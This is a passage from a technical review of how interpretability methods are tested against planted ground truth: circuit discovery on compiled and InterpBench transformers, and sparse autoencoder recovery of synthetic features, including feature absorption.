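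The choice also changes what the circuit is supposed to explain. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* illustrates this with the same sentence-completion task. Under zero ablation, the circuit must include whatever makes GPT-2 predict a name at all. Replacing values with their averages over similar sentences preserves that behavior, so the circuit only has to explain why GPT-2 predicts one name rather than the other. For the compiled network, the equivalent question is whether tracking position is part of computing a running proportion. The source code includes it, but an experimenter who only wants to know why two sequences get different answers could reasonably leave it out.

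A method that avoids ablation can still face this choice. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, treat circuit discovery as a compression problem. They take a few sentences that require the model to perform the task and a few similar ones for which the task has no right answer. They train a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of the attention heads and label each output with the dictionary entry that responds to it most strongly. They include a head in the circuit if it has many labels that occur only on the first kind of sentence.

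On three tasks in trained language models, O'Neill and Bui's method matched circuits that researchers had found by hand better than ACDC did, except in the edge scores for one task. But the method leaves out any head that does the same thing on both kinds of sentence, because that head gets the same labels on both. It would therefore miss the head that counts the length of a list, as resample ablation would. O'Neill and Bui find that their results depend on how they construct the comparison sentences, a choice that takes the place of the choice of ablation.

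### Learned masks and a faulty program

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tested a method that optimises faithfulness and size together and works on single neurons. Each neuron gets a mask value between 0 and 1, which says how much of its normal activity to keep and how much to replace with an ablated value. Training adjusts the masks to minimise

(mismatch with the network's output) + λ × (sum of the mask values),

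where λ sets the price of keeping a neuron. Over the course of training, the method makes the step between 0 and 1 steeper and steeper, until almost every neuron is either fully in or fully out.

They wrote four string-editing programs in RASP and compiled them with Tracr for sequences of four tokens.

| Program | Intended output for a b c d | Width of residual stream | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
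| copy | a b c d | 15 | 1 |
| reverse | d c b a | 37 | 4 |
| echo | a b c d d | 46 | 4 |
| swap | d b c a | 74 | 6 |

For copy, reverse and swap, the masks kept exactly the neurons that the program uses, and the circuits reproduced the network's output perfectly. Mondorf and colleagues left the start marker out of the comparison, so they counted a layer as outside the circuit if its only active neuron served the start marker. This answer key therefore also depends on a decision about what the circuit has to explain.

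The echo program contained a fault, and the compiled network got the right answer only 42 per cent of the time. The circuit fully reproduced the network's behaviour, including its errors. An explanation of the network should do this, and the method compares the circuit's output with the network's rather than with the right answer. A search that rewarded correct answers could have favoured a circuit that did better than 42 per cent, which would have misdescribed the network. The evidence that the masks found the right neurons is a little weaker for echo than for the other programs. The paper's main text claims recovery of every neuron in all four networks, but the appendix claims it for only three and reports only perfect faithfulness for echo.

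Other researchers have used compiled networks for the same purpose. Mondorf and colleagues describe this as a common check and mention that Edge Pruning, a method by Bhaskar and colleagues that learns masks over edges, was also tested this way.

### Why the planted circuit has no competitors

Compiled networks make these searches easy, as the x-proportion network illustrates. With one node each for the input, the output and the four layers, it has 15 possible edges and therefore 32,768 subgraphs. Under zero ablation, a subgraph is faithful if it contains the four working edges. The other 11 edges either carry nothing or lead to layers that don't use what they carry, so each can be included or left out, which gives 2,048 faithful subgraphs.

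All 2,048 faithful subgraphs contain the same four edges. Those four edges alone form the only faithful circuit that breaks if any single edge is removed, so the weaker and stronger grades of minimality all select the same circuit. Under resample ablation there are 4,096 faithful subgraphs, and again all of them contain a single smallest one. Greedy pruning finds this subgraph whatever order the edges are tried in.

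Rival circuits usually arise from redundancy. The combined XOR network had two formulas that could each compute the answer alone, and the six-node network contained copies that cancelled each other out. The x-proportion program computes each variable once, and Tracr stores each variable in its own directions. Since almost all the other weights are zero, there is no second route to the answer, and there are no two components that do harm when removed separately but none when removed together.

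The zeros also produce a clear gap between edges that matter and edges that don't. Trained networks have no such gap. In their main experiment, for example, Mondorf and colleagues trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters on ten string-editing operations and searched for a copying circuit at several values of λ. Faithfulness ranges from 0 to 1.

| λ | Share of activations kept | Faithfulness |
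|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.2% | 0.228 |
| 0.001 | 10.5% | 0.833 |
| 0.0001 | 13.3% | 0.943 |
| 0.00001 | 16.2% | 0.992 |
| 0.000001 | 29.8% | 0.999 |

Each increase in size makes the circuit slightly more faithful, but these figures don't show when it is complete, so the researcher has to decide. In the compiled copying network, the same method stopped at exactly the neurons in the program.

The choice of ablation also affected the trained network differently from the compiled x-proportion network, where changing the ablation only adds or removes one edge. When Mondorf and colleagues compared zero ablation with mean ablation in the trained network, they found circuits of similar size that often contained different neurons, especially for operations on a single string. Randomness in the search probably doesn't explain this, because repeated runs with the same ablation converged on the same circuit.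 The trained network has no planted mechanism to check against, so we can't tell which circuit is closer to the real mechanism, or whether both are parts of a larger one.

Lindner and colleagues expected compiled networks to be too easy a test. They advise treating success on them as a minimum bar and warn that a method might exploit their tidiness. One remedy they suggest is rotating the residual stream so that variables no longer line up with single dimensions. This would hinder a method that switches individual neurons on and off, since each variable would be spread over many of them. It wouldn't affect ACDC when applied to whole layers, because removing a layer's contribution subtracts the same vector in any coordinate system. Making ACDC's task harder would require changing the connections.

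### Squeezing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues also tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing them. Real transformers seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, whereas Tracr reserves separate dimensions for every variable, even in layers that never use it. They tested whether a network still carries out its program when its variables no longer have separate dimensions.

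The method uses a single matrix W to compress the residual stream from D dimensions to a smaller number, d. W projects each layer's output into the compressed stream, and its transpose maps the stream back to D dimensions as input to each layer. Training adjusts only W and leaves the compiled weights fixed. The training loss has two equally weighted parts. One penalises differences between the final outputs of the compressed and original networks, and the other penalises differences between their outputs at every layer, to keep the intermediate steps the same. Lindner and colleagues could have allowed a more flexible compression, for instance with a different matrix at each layer, but the compressed network would then have corresponded less closely to the original program.

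The x-proportion network shrank from 14 dimensions to six with almost no loss in performance, which declined only below six. Lindner and colleagues examined an eight-dimensional version to see what W had kept. The variables that matter most for the answer (is_x, frac_prevs and the indicator for the token x) mostly had their own dimensions. W had discarded the indicators for the tokens a, b and c, which the program never needs. The positions shared overlapping directions, an instance of superposition. This overlap does little harm because each token has only one position, so the position indicators are never active together.

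The indicator for x and the variable is_x also overlapped partly, which makes sense because they carry nearly the same information. Principal component analysis, which reduces dimensions by keeping the directions with the most variation, was less selective about what the task needs. Lindner and colleagues could interpret these results only because they knew the program, and therefore which directions to look for.

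Here compression removed unused parts of the planted program. A compiled network is therefore not necessarily the smallest implementation of its program. Tracr doesn't guarantee that it is, and it also assigns blocks to layers by rules of thumb, which can leave a network with more layers than it needs.

The second network sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller. This count (target_pos) is the number's position in the sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 30, 10, 20, the counts are 2, 0 and 1. An attention head then moves each number to its position. Tracr stores target_pos as a one-hot code, with a separate dimension for each possible position, so position 2 in a list of three is (0, 0, 1).

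The compressed sorting network gave almost perfectly correct answers, but its layers' outputs differed from the original's. The average cosine similarity between them, which would be 1 if their directions matched, stayed at about 0.8. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to target_pos, which the compressed network seems to store as a number along a single dimension, with position 2 stored as the value 2.

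Whether the compressed network still carries out the program depends on how detailed the description of the program is. The network apparently still counts the smaller numbers and then moves each number to its place, so a description at that level would fit both networks. However, its encodings are more compact than the planted ones. Training produced these encodings even though the loss penalised departures from the original layers and only W could change.

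The compressed network encodes target_pos as a single number, which is more compact than the one-hot code in Tracr's annotations. Scoring against those annotations would therefore penalize a method that correctly reported the single number and reward one that wrongly reported the one-hot code. Lindner and colleagues accept that the compiler's labels are no longer an exact ground truth after compression, and they call this a setback for building compression into Tracr.

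## Circuits trained into realistic networks: InterpBench

Compressing a compiled network made it more realistic but also changed some of the encodings the compiler had labelled. For InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues instead trained new networks to follow the programs. Circuit-discovery methods find the planted edges less reliably in these networks than in compiled ones. Some methods return circuits that are the same size as the planted circuit and reproduce the network's answers at least as well.

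### Training a network to respond as the program would

Interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts from a high-level causal model. This is a small graph of variables that specifies which variable depends on which. For most of InterpBench, the causal model is a transformer compiled with Tracr. The training then works like this:

1. The experimenters map each variable in the causal model to a part of the new network, such as an attention head or an MLP.
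2. They draw two inputs, a base and a source, and pick one variable.
3. They run the causal model on the base, but give the chosen variable the value it takes on the source.
4. They make the same swap in the network, replacing the activations of the part mapped to that variable.
5. They adjust the network's weights to bring its output closer to the causal model's.

The program that computes the running proportion of x's is one of InterpBench's tasks. With x a c x as the base and a x x c as the source again, the program outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 when is_x is taken from the source. The network has to output the same four numbers when the MLP assigned to is_x gets its activations from the source. If that MLP carried some other information, the output would be wrong and training would change the weights.

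### A loophole outside the circuit

IIT never swaps the parts of the network that have no counterpart in the causal model, so they can contribute to the computation without penalty. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that should compute 3x + 2 and has three nodes, only one of them in the circuit. The table shows two ways this could go wrong, with x = 1 as the base and x = 4 as the source. Each network outputs the sum of its three nodes.

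| Circuit node | Other two nodes | Normal output | Output after swapping the circuit node | Output after swapping the first of the other nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x + 2 | x and −x | 5 | 14 | 8 |
| x | twice the circuit node, and 2 | 5 | 14 | 11 |

Both networks pass IIT, because 3 × 4 + 2 is 14. In the first, the other two nodes cancel, so they don't help produce the output, but disturbing either one alone damages it. In the second, the supposed circuit does only part of the multiplication. A method that reported the doubling node as part of the circuit would be right, but it would be marked wrong against the answer key.

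Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds swaps outside the circuit. For a base b and a source s, the network N pays three penalties:

Loss(C(b; V ← s), N(b; P ← s)) + w · Loss(y, N(b; U ← s)) + Loss(y, N(b)).

Here C is the causal model, V is one of its variables, P is the part of the network mapped to V, U is a part outside the circuit, and y is the correct output for b. The arrow means that a part takes its value from s. The first term is IIT, the second penalises any effect of swapping U, and the third penalises wrong answers in ordinary runs. In the 3x + 2 example, the second term would penalise the outputs 8 and 11, since both should have been 5.

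For their 16 main networks, Gupta and colleagues swapped one outside part at a time. This allows backup behaviour, in which other outside parts compensate for the swapped one. So when they trained 69 more networks, they selected each outside part with 50 per cent probability and swapped all the selected parts at once.

The second penalty makes the answer key more reliable, but it also suppresses the redundancy that produces compact alternatives. InterpBench includes a network trained to carry a simplified version of the circuit found in GPT-2 Small for supplying the right name. In this network, swapping any circuit part changed the output at least 48 per cent of the time, and swapping an outside part changed it at most 0.1 per cent of the time. In GPT-2 Small itself, the averages were 2.8 per cent inside the published circuit and 0.9 per cent outside it, and some outside parts had larger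 effects than some inside. These averages exclude GPT-2's first MLP, which had an effect of 99.9 per cent but which the published analysis did not study. Finding the smallest circuit should therefore be easier in InterpBench than in an ordinary language model.

### Eighty-six networks and the evidence for their circuits

InterpBench has 86 networks. Gupta and colleagues based 85 of them on programs, taking 59 from TracrBench, an existing collection, and having GPT-4 write the other 26. The remaining network is the one for names. The tasks include reversing a list, removing consecutive duplicates, flagging spam keywords and checking whether numbers are prime. The new networks have up to four attention heads per layer, compared with one or two in most of the compiled ones, so they have spare heads that a method could wrongly include.

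Gupta and colleagues trained each of the 16 main networks until it passed every swap test on validation data, inside and outside the circuit. They then measured how often swapping a single part changed the output. For 11 of the 16 tasks, swapping any part of the circuit always changed it. Swapping a part outside the circuit changed the output at most 9 per cent of the time in the running-proportion network, at most 4 per cent in one other, and at most 1 per cent in the rest. In networks trained without the strict penalty, parts outside the circuit had much larger effects.

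The planted circuit isn't always minimal, though. In a task that copies its input, at least one part of the circuit had an effect that rounds to zero. A method that correctly leaves this part out will still have lower recall.

Replacing parts with their average values separated the circuit from the rest of the network as well as swapping did, but replacing them with zeros (zero ablation) did not. In a network that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far, zeroing a part outside the circuit changed a median of 75 per cent of outputs. In the spam detector, zeroing the circuit parts had no effect, while zeroing one outside part changed 10 per cent of outputs. Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Strict training only requires an outside part to have the same influence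 whatever the input, so the rest of the network can come to depend on that constant influence, which zeroing removes.

A harder check replaces all the parts outside the planted circuit at once. When these parts were replaced with averages, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63 to 100 per cent. None of the running-proportion network's outputs were within 0.05 of the right value, and only 84 per cent were within 0.25, a loose tolerance for a number between 0 and 1. So in some of the main networks, the planted circuit doesn't reproduce the behaviour on its own. It would be reasonable for a method that required faithfulness under this ablation to return a different circuit.

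### Recovery scores

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 main networks. Two of them, ACDC and subnetwork probing, also appear in the Tracr tests. The third is a version of subnetwork probing that learns a mask for each edge instead of each node. The fourth, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping each edge, so edges don't have to be tested one by one. The fifth, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradients at several points between the two inputs, which is more accurate when the effect isn't linear.

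ACDC did significantly better than every method except EAP-IG. A randomly drawn ACDC score would be higher than a randomly drawn EAP score about 91 per cent of the time. The figure is 74 per cent against node-based subnetwork probing and only 56 per cent against EAP-IG. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in these networks were very small, perhaps because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. This could explain why EAP and subnetwork probing did poorly. If so, the problem is in how these methods search for circuits, and the benchmark's training procedure helped to cause it.

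In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) reran the five methods on 16 networks, 15 from InterpBench and one new. They chose the networks so that no two had closely related programs or circuits. They also limited each method to circuits no larger than the planted one and counted the correct edges. The last column gives a behavioural error averaged over a range of circuit sizes, where 0 would mean the circuits matched the network perfectly at every size.

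| Method | ROC AUC (median) | Precision at planted size (median) | Recall at planted size (median) | Behavioural error (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.168 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.138 |

The methods look much better in the first column, which shows ROC AUC, than in the next two. This tends to happen with ROC AUC when the planted circuit is a small part of the network, and here the median planted circuit contains only 5.7 per cent of the edges.

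Behavioural error doesn't follow recall either. EAP recovered the largest share of planted edges but had the largest error, while edge-based subnetwork probing recovered less than half of them and had nearly the smallest error. Tan and colleagues point out that a subgraph can preserve the behaviour without containing the known circuit's edges. Subnetwork probing learns masks that preserve behaviour with few edges, so some of its apparent errors may come from finding compact alternatives to the planted circuit.

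These searches recovered circuits more easily from plain Tracr networks. Once the answer key matched the ablation, ACDC and subnetwork probing recovered both compiled circuits perfectly. Gupta and colleagues compared compiled and trained networks directly, but only for ACDC. Its edge scores were at least as high on the compiled network for all but five tasks, and its node scores were at least as high for almost all tasks. Both networks in each comparison implemented the same program, so recovery was harder because of how the trained network implemented it.

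### Missing edges and equally good circuits

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted how many edges one would have to add or remove to turn each method's circuit into the planted one. They used the 16 main networks and the one for names. The average was 2.98 edges for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. Most of these errors were missing edges, which made up 75 per cent of the total for EAP-IG and 72 per cent for EAP.

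Yin and colleagues also tested their own method, CircuitLasso, which doesn't swap anything. It predicts each component's activity as a weighted sum of the activity of earlier components and penalises the absolute size of the weights, so most become zero. CircuitLasso was off by 3.16 edges on average, and 81 per cent of its errors were missing edges. A sparsity penalty would tend to cause this, since it removes weak but real connections along with spurious ones, but the balance between missing and extra edges also depends on the cut-off.

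The best evidence about alternatives of equal size comes from *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They took ten InterpBench networks with large circuits, ran each method 30 times per network, and required every circuit to have exactly as many edges as the planted one. They then replaced the signals on all other edges with values from another input and counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full network. The table shows the average percentages for four of the tasks.

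| Task | Planted circuit | EAP-IG | ACDC | Subnetwork probing, edges | EAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the list | 97.78 | 100.00 | 98.46 | 99.38 | 99.70 |
| Return the last element | 97.33 | 99.79 | 97.83 | 99.49 | 97.07 |
| Double the first half | 98.22 | 99.70 | 97.84 | 93.85 | 98.01 |
| Divide by the largest element | 100.00 | 100.00 | 97.19 | 99.97 | 25.82 |

EAP-IG's circuits did better than the planted circuit on nine of the ten tasks and tied with it on the tenth, which was to divide by the largest element. The 30 runs on that task returned 30 different circuits, with an average agreement of 100 per cent. At most one of them can be the planted circuit, so at least 29 are compact alternatives by this test.

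Many of these alternatives may differ from the planted circuit only trivially. To express InterpBench's circuits as edges, Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of every circuit component, which gave circuits of 72 to 587 edges. Some of these connections presumably carry nothing that later components use, and a method could swap one for another unused edge without changing the computation. Agreement scores can't distinguish such variants from circuits that work differently.

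Geng and colleagues also tested whether a common faithfulness score, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can be used to pick the right circuit from a pair. They randomly exchanged some of the planted circuit's edges for others and compared the edited circuits with the original. When they used values from other inputs, an edited circuit that agreed with the network less often than the planted one received a better score in at most 9.3 per cent of comparisons on any task, and the agreement of those circuits was on average no more than 0.34 percentage points lower. Using zeros could give much worse results. On a task that swaps neighbouring elements, the edited circuit wrongly received the better score in 72 per cent of comparisons, and those circuits agreed with the network 61 percentage points less often than the planted one.

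A better search wouldn't fix this, because the criterion itself ranks the worse circuit higher. Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to the replaced signals, which put the remaining components in conditions they don't normally operate in. They selected 50 cases on InterpBench networks where the score ranked the worse circuit higher. When they restored some of the original signals outside the circuits, the score ranked the better circuit higher in 47 of them. But "better" here means closer agreement with the network's answers, and by that standard most of EAP-IG's circuits are better than the planted one. The experiment therefore shows that two tests of behaviour conflict, and neither measures whether a method has recovered the mechanism.

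### Later use and the programs that dropped out

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, includes an InterpBench network alongside ordinary language models. MIB's main measures for the ordinary models are behavioural because nobody knows their true circuits. Researchers have since used MIB to improve how methods turn edge scores into circuits. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), for example, reports that EAP-IG can give the same edge a positive score on some inputs and a negative one on others, and proposes selection rules that make the circuits more faithful. Behavioural error and recall diverged considerably in the tests by Tan and colleagues, so these gains in faithfulness may not necessarily bring a circuit closer to a planted one.

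The scoring procedure also affects which method ranks highest. MIB evaluates circuits at ten fixed sizes. When Tan and colleagues built their ROC curves that way, EAP-IG had the highest median, but ACDC did when they used every available cut-off.

Tan and colleagues also tried to extend InterpBench with 30 more programs from TracrBench. They trained a network for each program with SIIT and checked whether it gave the right outputs on new inputs. Twenty-one networks failed, one program didn't compile within the time limit, and eight networks remained.

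A recovery rate computed on those eight would apply only to programs that this training can plant in a network. A method that recovered all eight circuits would score 100 per cent, but on only 27 per cent of the programs tried. The failed networks can't count as misses, because they don't carry out their programs and so have no known circuit to recover. But the programs that were planted successfully may well have simpler circuits, in which case the rate would overstate how well the method works on computations in general. The check also covered only outputs, and a network can produce the right outputs through a different mechanism.

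The eight new networks hardly affect the scores in the table of five methods, since only one of them was in that test. But the same kind of selection applies to InterpBench as a whole, because Gupta and colleagues kept training their main networks until they met the targets, and a program whose network never met them would have been left out.

A single recovery rate averaged over the full benchmark would also count a few simple circuits many times. Of the 84 InterpBench networks based on programs, Tan and colleagues excluded one as defective and 48 because their circuits were the same as those of eight others, leaving 35. Many of the tasks apply one function to each number, such as a sine or a cube, and a single MLP can probably do this whatever the function is.

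### Fixed responses, free weights

One objection is that this training fixes how the network responds to swaps but not how its weights produce those responses, so many settings of the weights could pass the same tests. InterpBench specifies its circuits only down to whole attention heads and MLPs, so a head can do its job through which positions it attends to, what it copies from them, or both. Gupta and colleagues therefore count a whole head as found if a method finds any of its inputs.

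InterpBench gives two kinds of evidence on this. First, the circuits also passed the test with average values, which were not used in training. This supports the claim that the right components matter, but it is still a test of responses. Second, the paper compares the networks' weights with those of ordinarily trained networks. For the running-proportion task, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two weight distributions was 0.16 for the SIIT network and 6.87 for the compiled one.

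The weight comparison is good evidence that the networks are realistic, but it doesn't help establish that they contain the planted circuit. A network trained without the strict penalty was slightly closer to the ordinary network, with a divergence of 0.12, even though Gupta and colleagues had already concluded that such networks do not implement their circuits correctly.

InterpBench's ground-truth circuits are adequate for testing methods that choose among heads and MLPs. They can't show whether a method has correctly divided the weights inside one of those components, because Gupta and colleagues left that division to be determined by training.

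## Designed features and sparse dictionaries: when the sparser answer is the wrong one

InterpBench doesn't specify how a network's heads and MLPs represent the values they pass on. Researchers often study those representations with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which O'Neill and Bui use to label attention heads. To test an SAE, researchers usually generate activations artificially instead of taking them from a network. They choose some directions, add them in random combinations, and check whether the SAE finds the directions they chose. The known mechanism in these tests is only a way of representing information, not a whole computation, but the SAE still has to find it by searching for a compact description.

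### Rewriting activations as a short list

A layer's activations on one input form a vector x, often with hundreds or thousands of numbers. An SAE rewrites x as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Its encoder reads x and gives each dictionary entry, or latent, a strength that is usually zero and normally never negative. Its decoder multiplies each latent's direction d by its strength z and adds up the results:

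x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

(squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the strengths),

where λ sets the price of activity. The sum of the strengths stands in for the number of active latents, which gradient descent can't reduce directly. Some designs fix the number instead. TopK keeps the k strongest latents on each input, while BatchTopK keeps k per input on average.

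Ayonrinde and Pearce describe an SAE as a way of sending messages. The sender transmits how strongly each latent is active, and a receiver who already has the decoder rebuilds the activations from those strengths. The decoder has to be sent only once, so with enough data, the length of the explanation is mostly the number of bits needed to specify which latents are active and how strongly.

### Making activations with a known answer

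A synthetic activation is also a weighted sum of directions, called features, and the experimenter decides how often each feature is active, how strong it is and which features occur together. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) draws one normally distributed random number per feature and switches the feature on if the number exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 1.28 for a feature that should be active on 10 per cent of inputs. Correlating the random numbers makes features occur together more or less often than they would by chance. To create a hierarchy, the benchmark then switches off every child feature whose parent is off.

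Recovery is easy to score by the cosine similarity between each planted feature and the latent whose direction is closest to it.

### How a child feature absorbs its parent

Suppose a child feature is active on 10 per cent of inputs, always together with its parent, and the parent is active alone on another 20 per cent. For example, the feature for the word "short" always occurs with the feature for starting with S. Two dictionaries can reconstruct these activations perfectly. The planted one has one latent for the parent and another for the child. In the absorbing one, the second latent points in the direction of parent plus child, so the parent's latent can stay off whenever the child is present.

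| Input | Share of inputs | Active in the planted dictionary | Active in the absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 70% | none | none |
| Parent alone | 20% | parent | parent |
| Parent and child | 10% | parent, child | parent-plus-child |
| Average number active | | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Both dictionaries have zero error, so any positive penalty on activity gives the absorbing one a lower loss. A perfect optimiser would therefore return it, and anyone who treated its first latent as a detector for the parent would miss a third of the cases.

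Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this feature absorption and proved that training can slide into it gradually. Let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The encoder subtracts δ times the child's strength when it computes the parent's latent, and the decoder adds δ times the parent's direction to the child's latent. On an input with both features, the parent's latent then has strength 1 − δ and the child's has strength 1, and the output is

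(1 − δ) × parent + (child + δ × parent) = parent + child.

Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, while the average sum of strengths is 0.2 + 0.1 × (2 − δ), which falls steadily from 0.4 to 0.3. Gradient descent has no barrier to cross. (The proof lets the absorbing direction grow longer than 1. If every direction must have length 1, the final sum is about 0.34, which is still below 0.4.)

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. One was active on 25 per cent of inputs and the others on 5 per cent each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all four perfectly. When one of the rare features occurred only with the common one, still on 5 per cent of inputs, the SAE learned the absorbing pair but recovered the other two features perfectly.

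*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a general condition under which dictionary learning keeps planted features separate, which is that switching one off leaves the range of the others unchanged. A nested pair violates this condition, because switching off the parent forces the child to zero. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the planted features are an optimal solution when they are so rare that almost no input contains more than one, provided the dictionary is large enough and the features' directions have no positive overlap. This guarantee doesn't cover a nested child, because the child never occurs without its parent.

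One could object that the absorbing dictionary is wrong only because the experimenter chose the parent and child as the true features. Every activation in the example is zero, the parent direction, or the sum of parent and child. An experimenter could have produced the same data by planting the parent direction and the sum as two features that never occur together, and the absorbing dictionary would then be correct. No method that uses only the activations could distinguish the two designs.

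This objection is weaker when the features vary in strength. The absorbing latent fixes the ratio of parent to child, so it can't reproduce inputs with a different ratio. Chanin and colleagues tested this by letting the parent's strength vary slightly, and found partial absorption. With both features at strength 1, the absorbing latent had a strength of 1.27 and the parent's latent added a correction of 0.22. Their total of 1.49 is well below the planted dictionary's total of 2. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, its latent switched off completely, which left a small error. The two dictionaries no longer fit the data equally well, but the absorbing one still scored better on the criterion.

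### When one direction replaces a whole family

Sparsity can also remove the children. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, plant a family of child directions, each made of a shared parent direction plus α times a direction of its own. If k children are active, representing each one separately gives no error and costs λk. Using the parent's direction alone costs only λ but leaves an error of α²k. The single direction is cheaper once

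λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1).

With three active children and α² = 0.5, for example, the threshold is 0.75. They also call this absorption, although here the parent's latent replaces the children's latents.

Their formula predicted the switch to within 15 per cent in all 30 synthetic settings. That check compared the two strategies by calculation, so it gives little evidence about what training finds. When they trained TopK SAEs in 16 settings, the switch came within one step of the predicted budget in 12. The other four all had families of 16 children, and their SAEs kept the parent's direction alongside some of the child-specific ones.

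### A budget below the true number

Sparsity can also distort features that aren't nested. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted five features, each active on 40 per cent of inputs, so that two were active on average. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with a budget of two active latents recovered all five exactly. With a budget of 1.8, the SAE moved away from the planted dictionary even though training started from it. The latents for the other four features each took on a positive component of the correlated feature, or a negative component when the correlation was negative.

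Mixing features within a latent reduces reconstruction error when the limit on active latents leaves some active features without one. If a latent includes a little of a feature that often occurs with its own, it reconstructs part of what would otherwise be missing.

A larger test planted 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. With a budget of 11 active latents, the SAE recovered the features exactly. With a budget of five, it learned mixtures, and its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the planted dictionary under the same budget. Because the planted dictionary has the higher error, a better search would not find it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the budget is below the true number of active features, the planted dictionary isn't even a local minimum. With a budget of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many of its latents were still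 correct.

They then changed the budget during training. An SAE whose budget fell from 20 to 11 still learned the right features. One whose budget rose from two to 11 remained partly wrong. The planted dictionary was optimal under the criterion by the end of that run, but training failed to find it.

On a real network, nobody knows the right budget. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the one at which the SAE's directions overlap least, since directions that mix several features tend to have some of those features in common. In the 50-feature model, this overlap was lowest at a budget of 11. But even the correct budget wouldn't rule out absorption. In the parent-and-child example, both dictionaries can reconstruct everything with a budget of 0.4, so reconstruction error no longer distinguishes them.

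### Recovery with thousands of features

These toy models have more dimensions than features, whereas SAEs are meant for networks with far more features than dimensions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and sparsity budget. When all the features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, even though they explained about two-thirds of the variance in the activations. BatchTopK matched only three features with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

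When the data had a more realistic long tail of rare features, TopK recovered 43 per cent of the planted features and the other three SAEs recovered 7 to 9 per cent. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance with the same average number of active latents. Researchers usually compare SAEs on these two measures, which would rate the four dictionaries as equal even though TopK's contains about five times as many planted features as the others.

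The chosen feature frequencies help explain why the rare features are missing. The most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all activity, and the most common 43 per cent account for nearly 99 per cent. A dictionary can therefore omit the other 57 per cent and lose very little in reconstruction.

SynthSAEBench is larger and adds correlation and hierarchy among the features. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 features are active on each input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend a dictionary of only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. They treat each latent as a detector for its closest feature and calculate its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best SAE design averaged about 0.88. Simple classifiers given the correct labels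 reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained nearly all the information needed to detect those features.

The small dictionary encourages mixtures under this criterion, since 4,096 latents have to cover the activity of 16,384 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and regard it as the problem new designs should solve. A perfect score is still possible at this size. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds to the benchmark an artificial SAE that contains the first 4,096 planted directions and returns their exact strengths, so it scores 1 by construction.

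The matching pursuit design had the best reconstruction on SynthSAEBench but recovered features poorly. It chooses latents one at a time, each time taking the direction closest to what remains unexplained. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved but its recovery got worse. They conclude that matching pursuit exploits accidental overlaps between features.

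An SAE can fail to recover nested features without absorbing them. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) ran another researcher's pre-specified test of when SAEs recover planted features and when they merge them. The test plants 256 features in 64 dimensions and nests a chosen share of them in parent–child pairs. In 200 training runs, no SAE recovered the full set and none merged a pair, even when every feature belonged to one. Another 3,300 runs with a faster training method gave the same result. The SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but in each setting an average of at most 4.6 per cent of the features had their own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

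| Test | Planted features | Dimensions | Active per input | Latents | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 3,200 | 99.9% recovered |
| Korznikov and colleagues, long tail | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 3,200 | 43% recovered |
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 4,096 | F1 of about 0.88 |
| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | 4 to 8 | 128 to 512 | 4.6% recovered |

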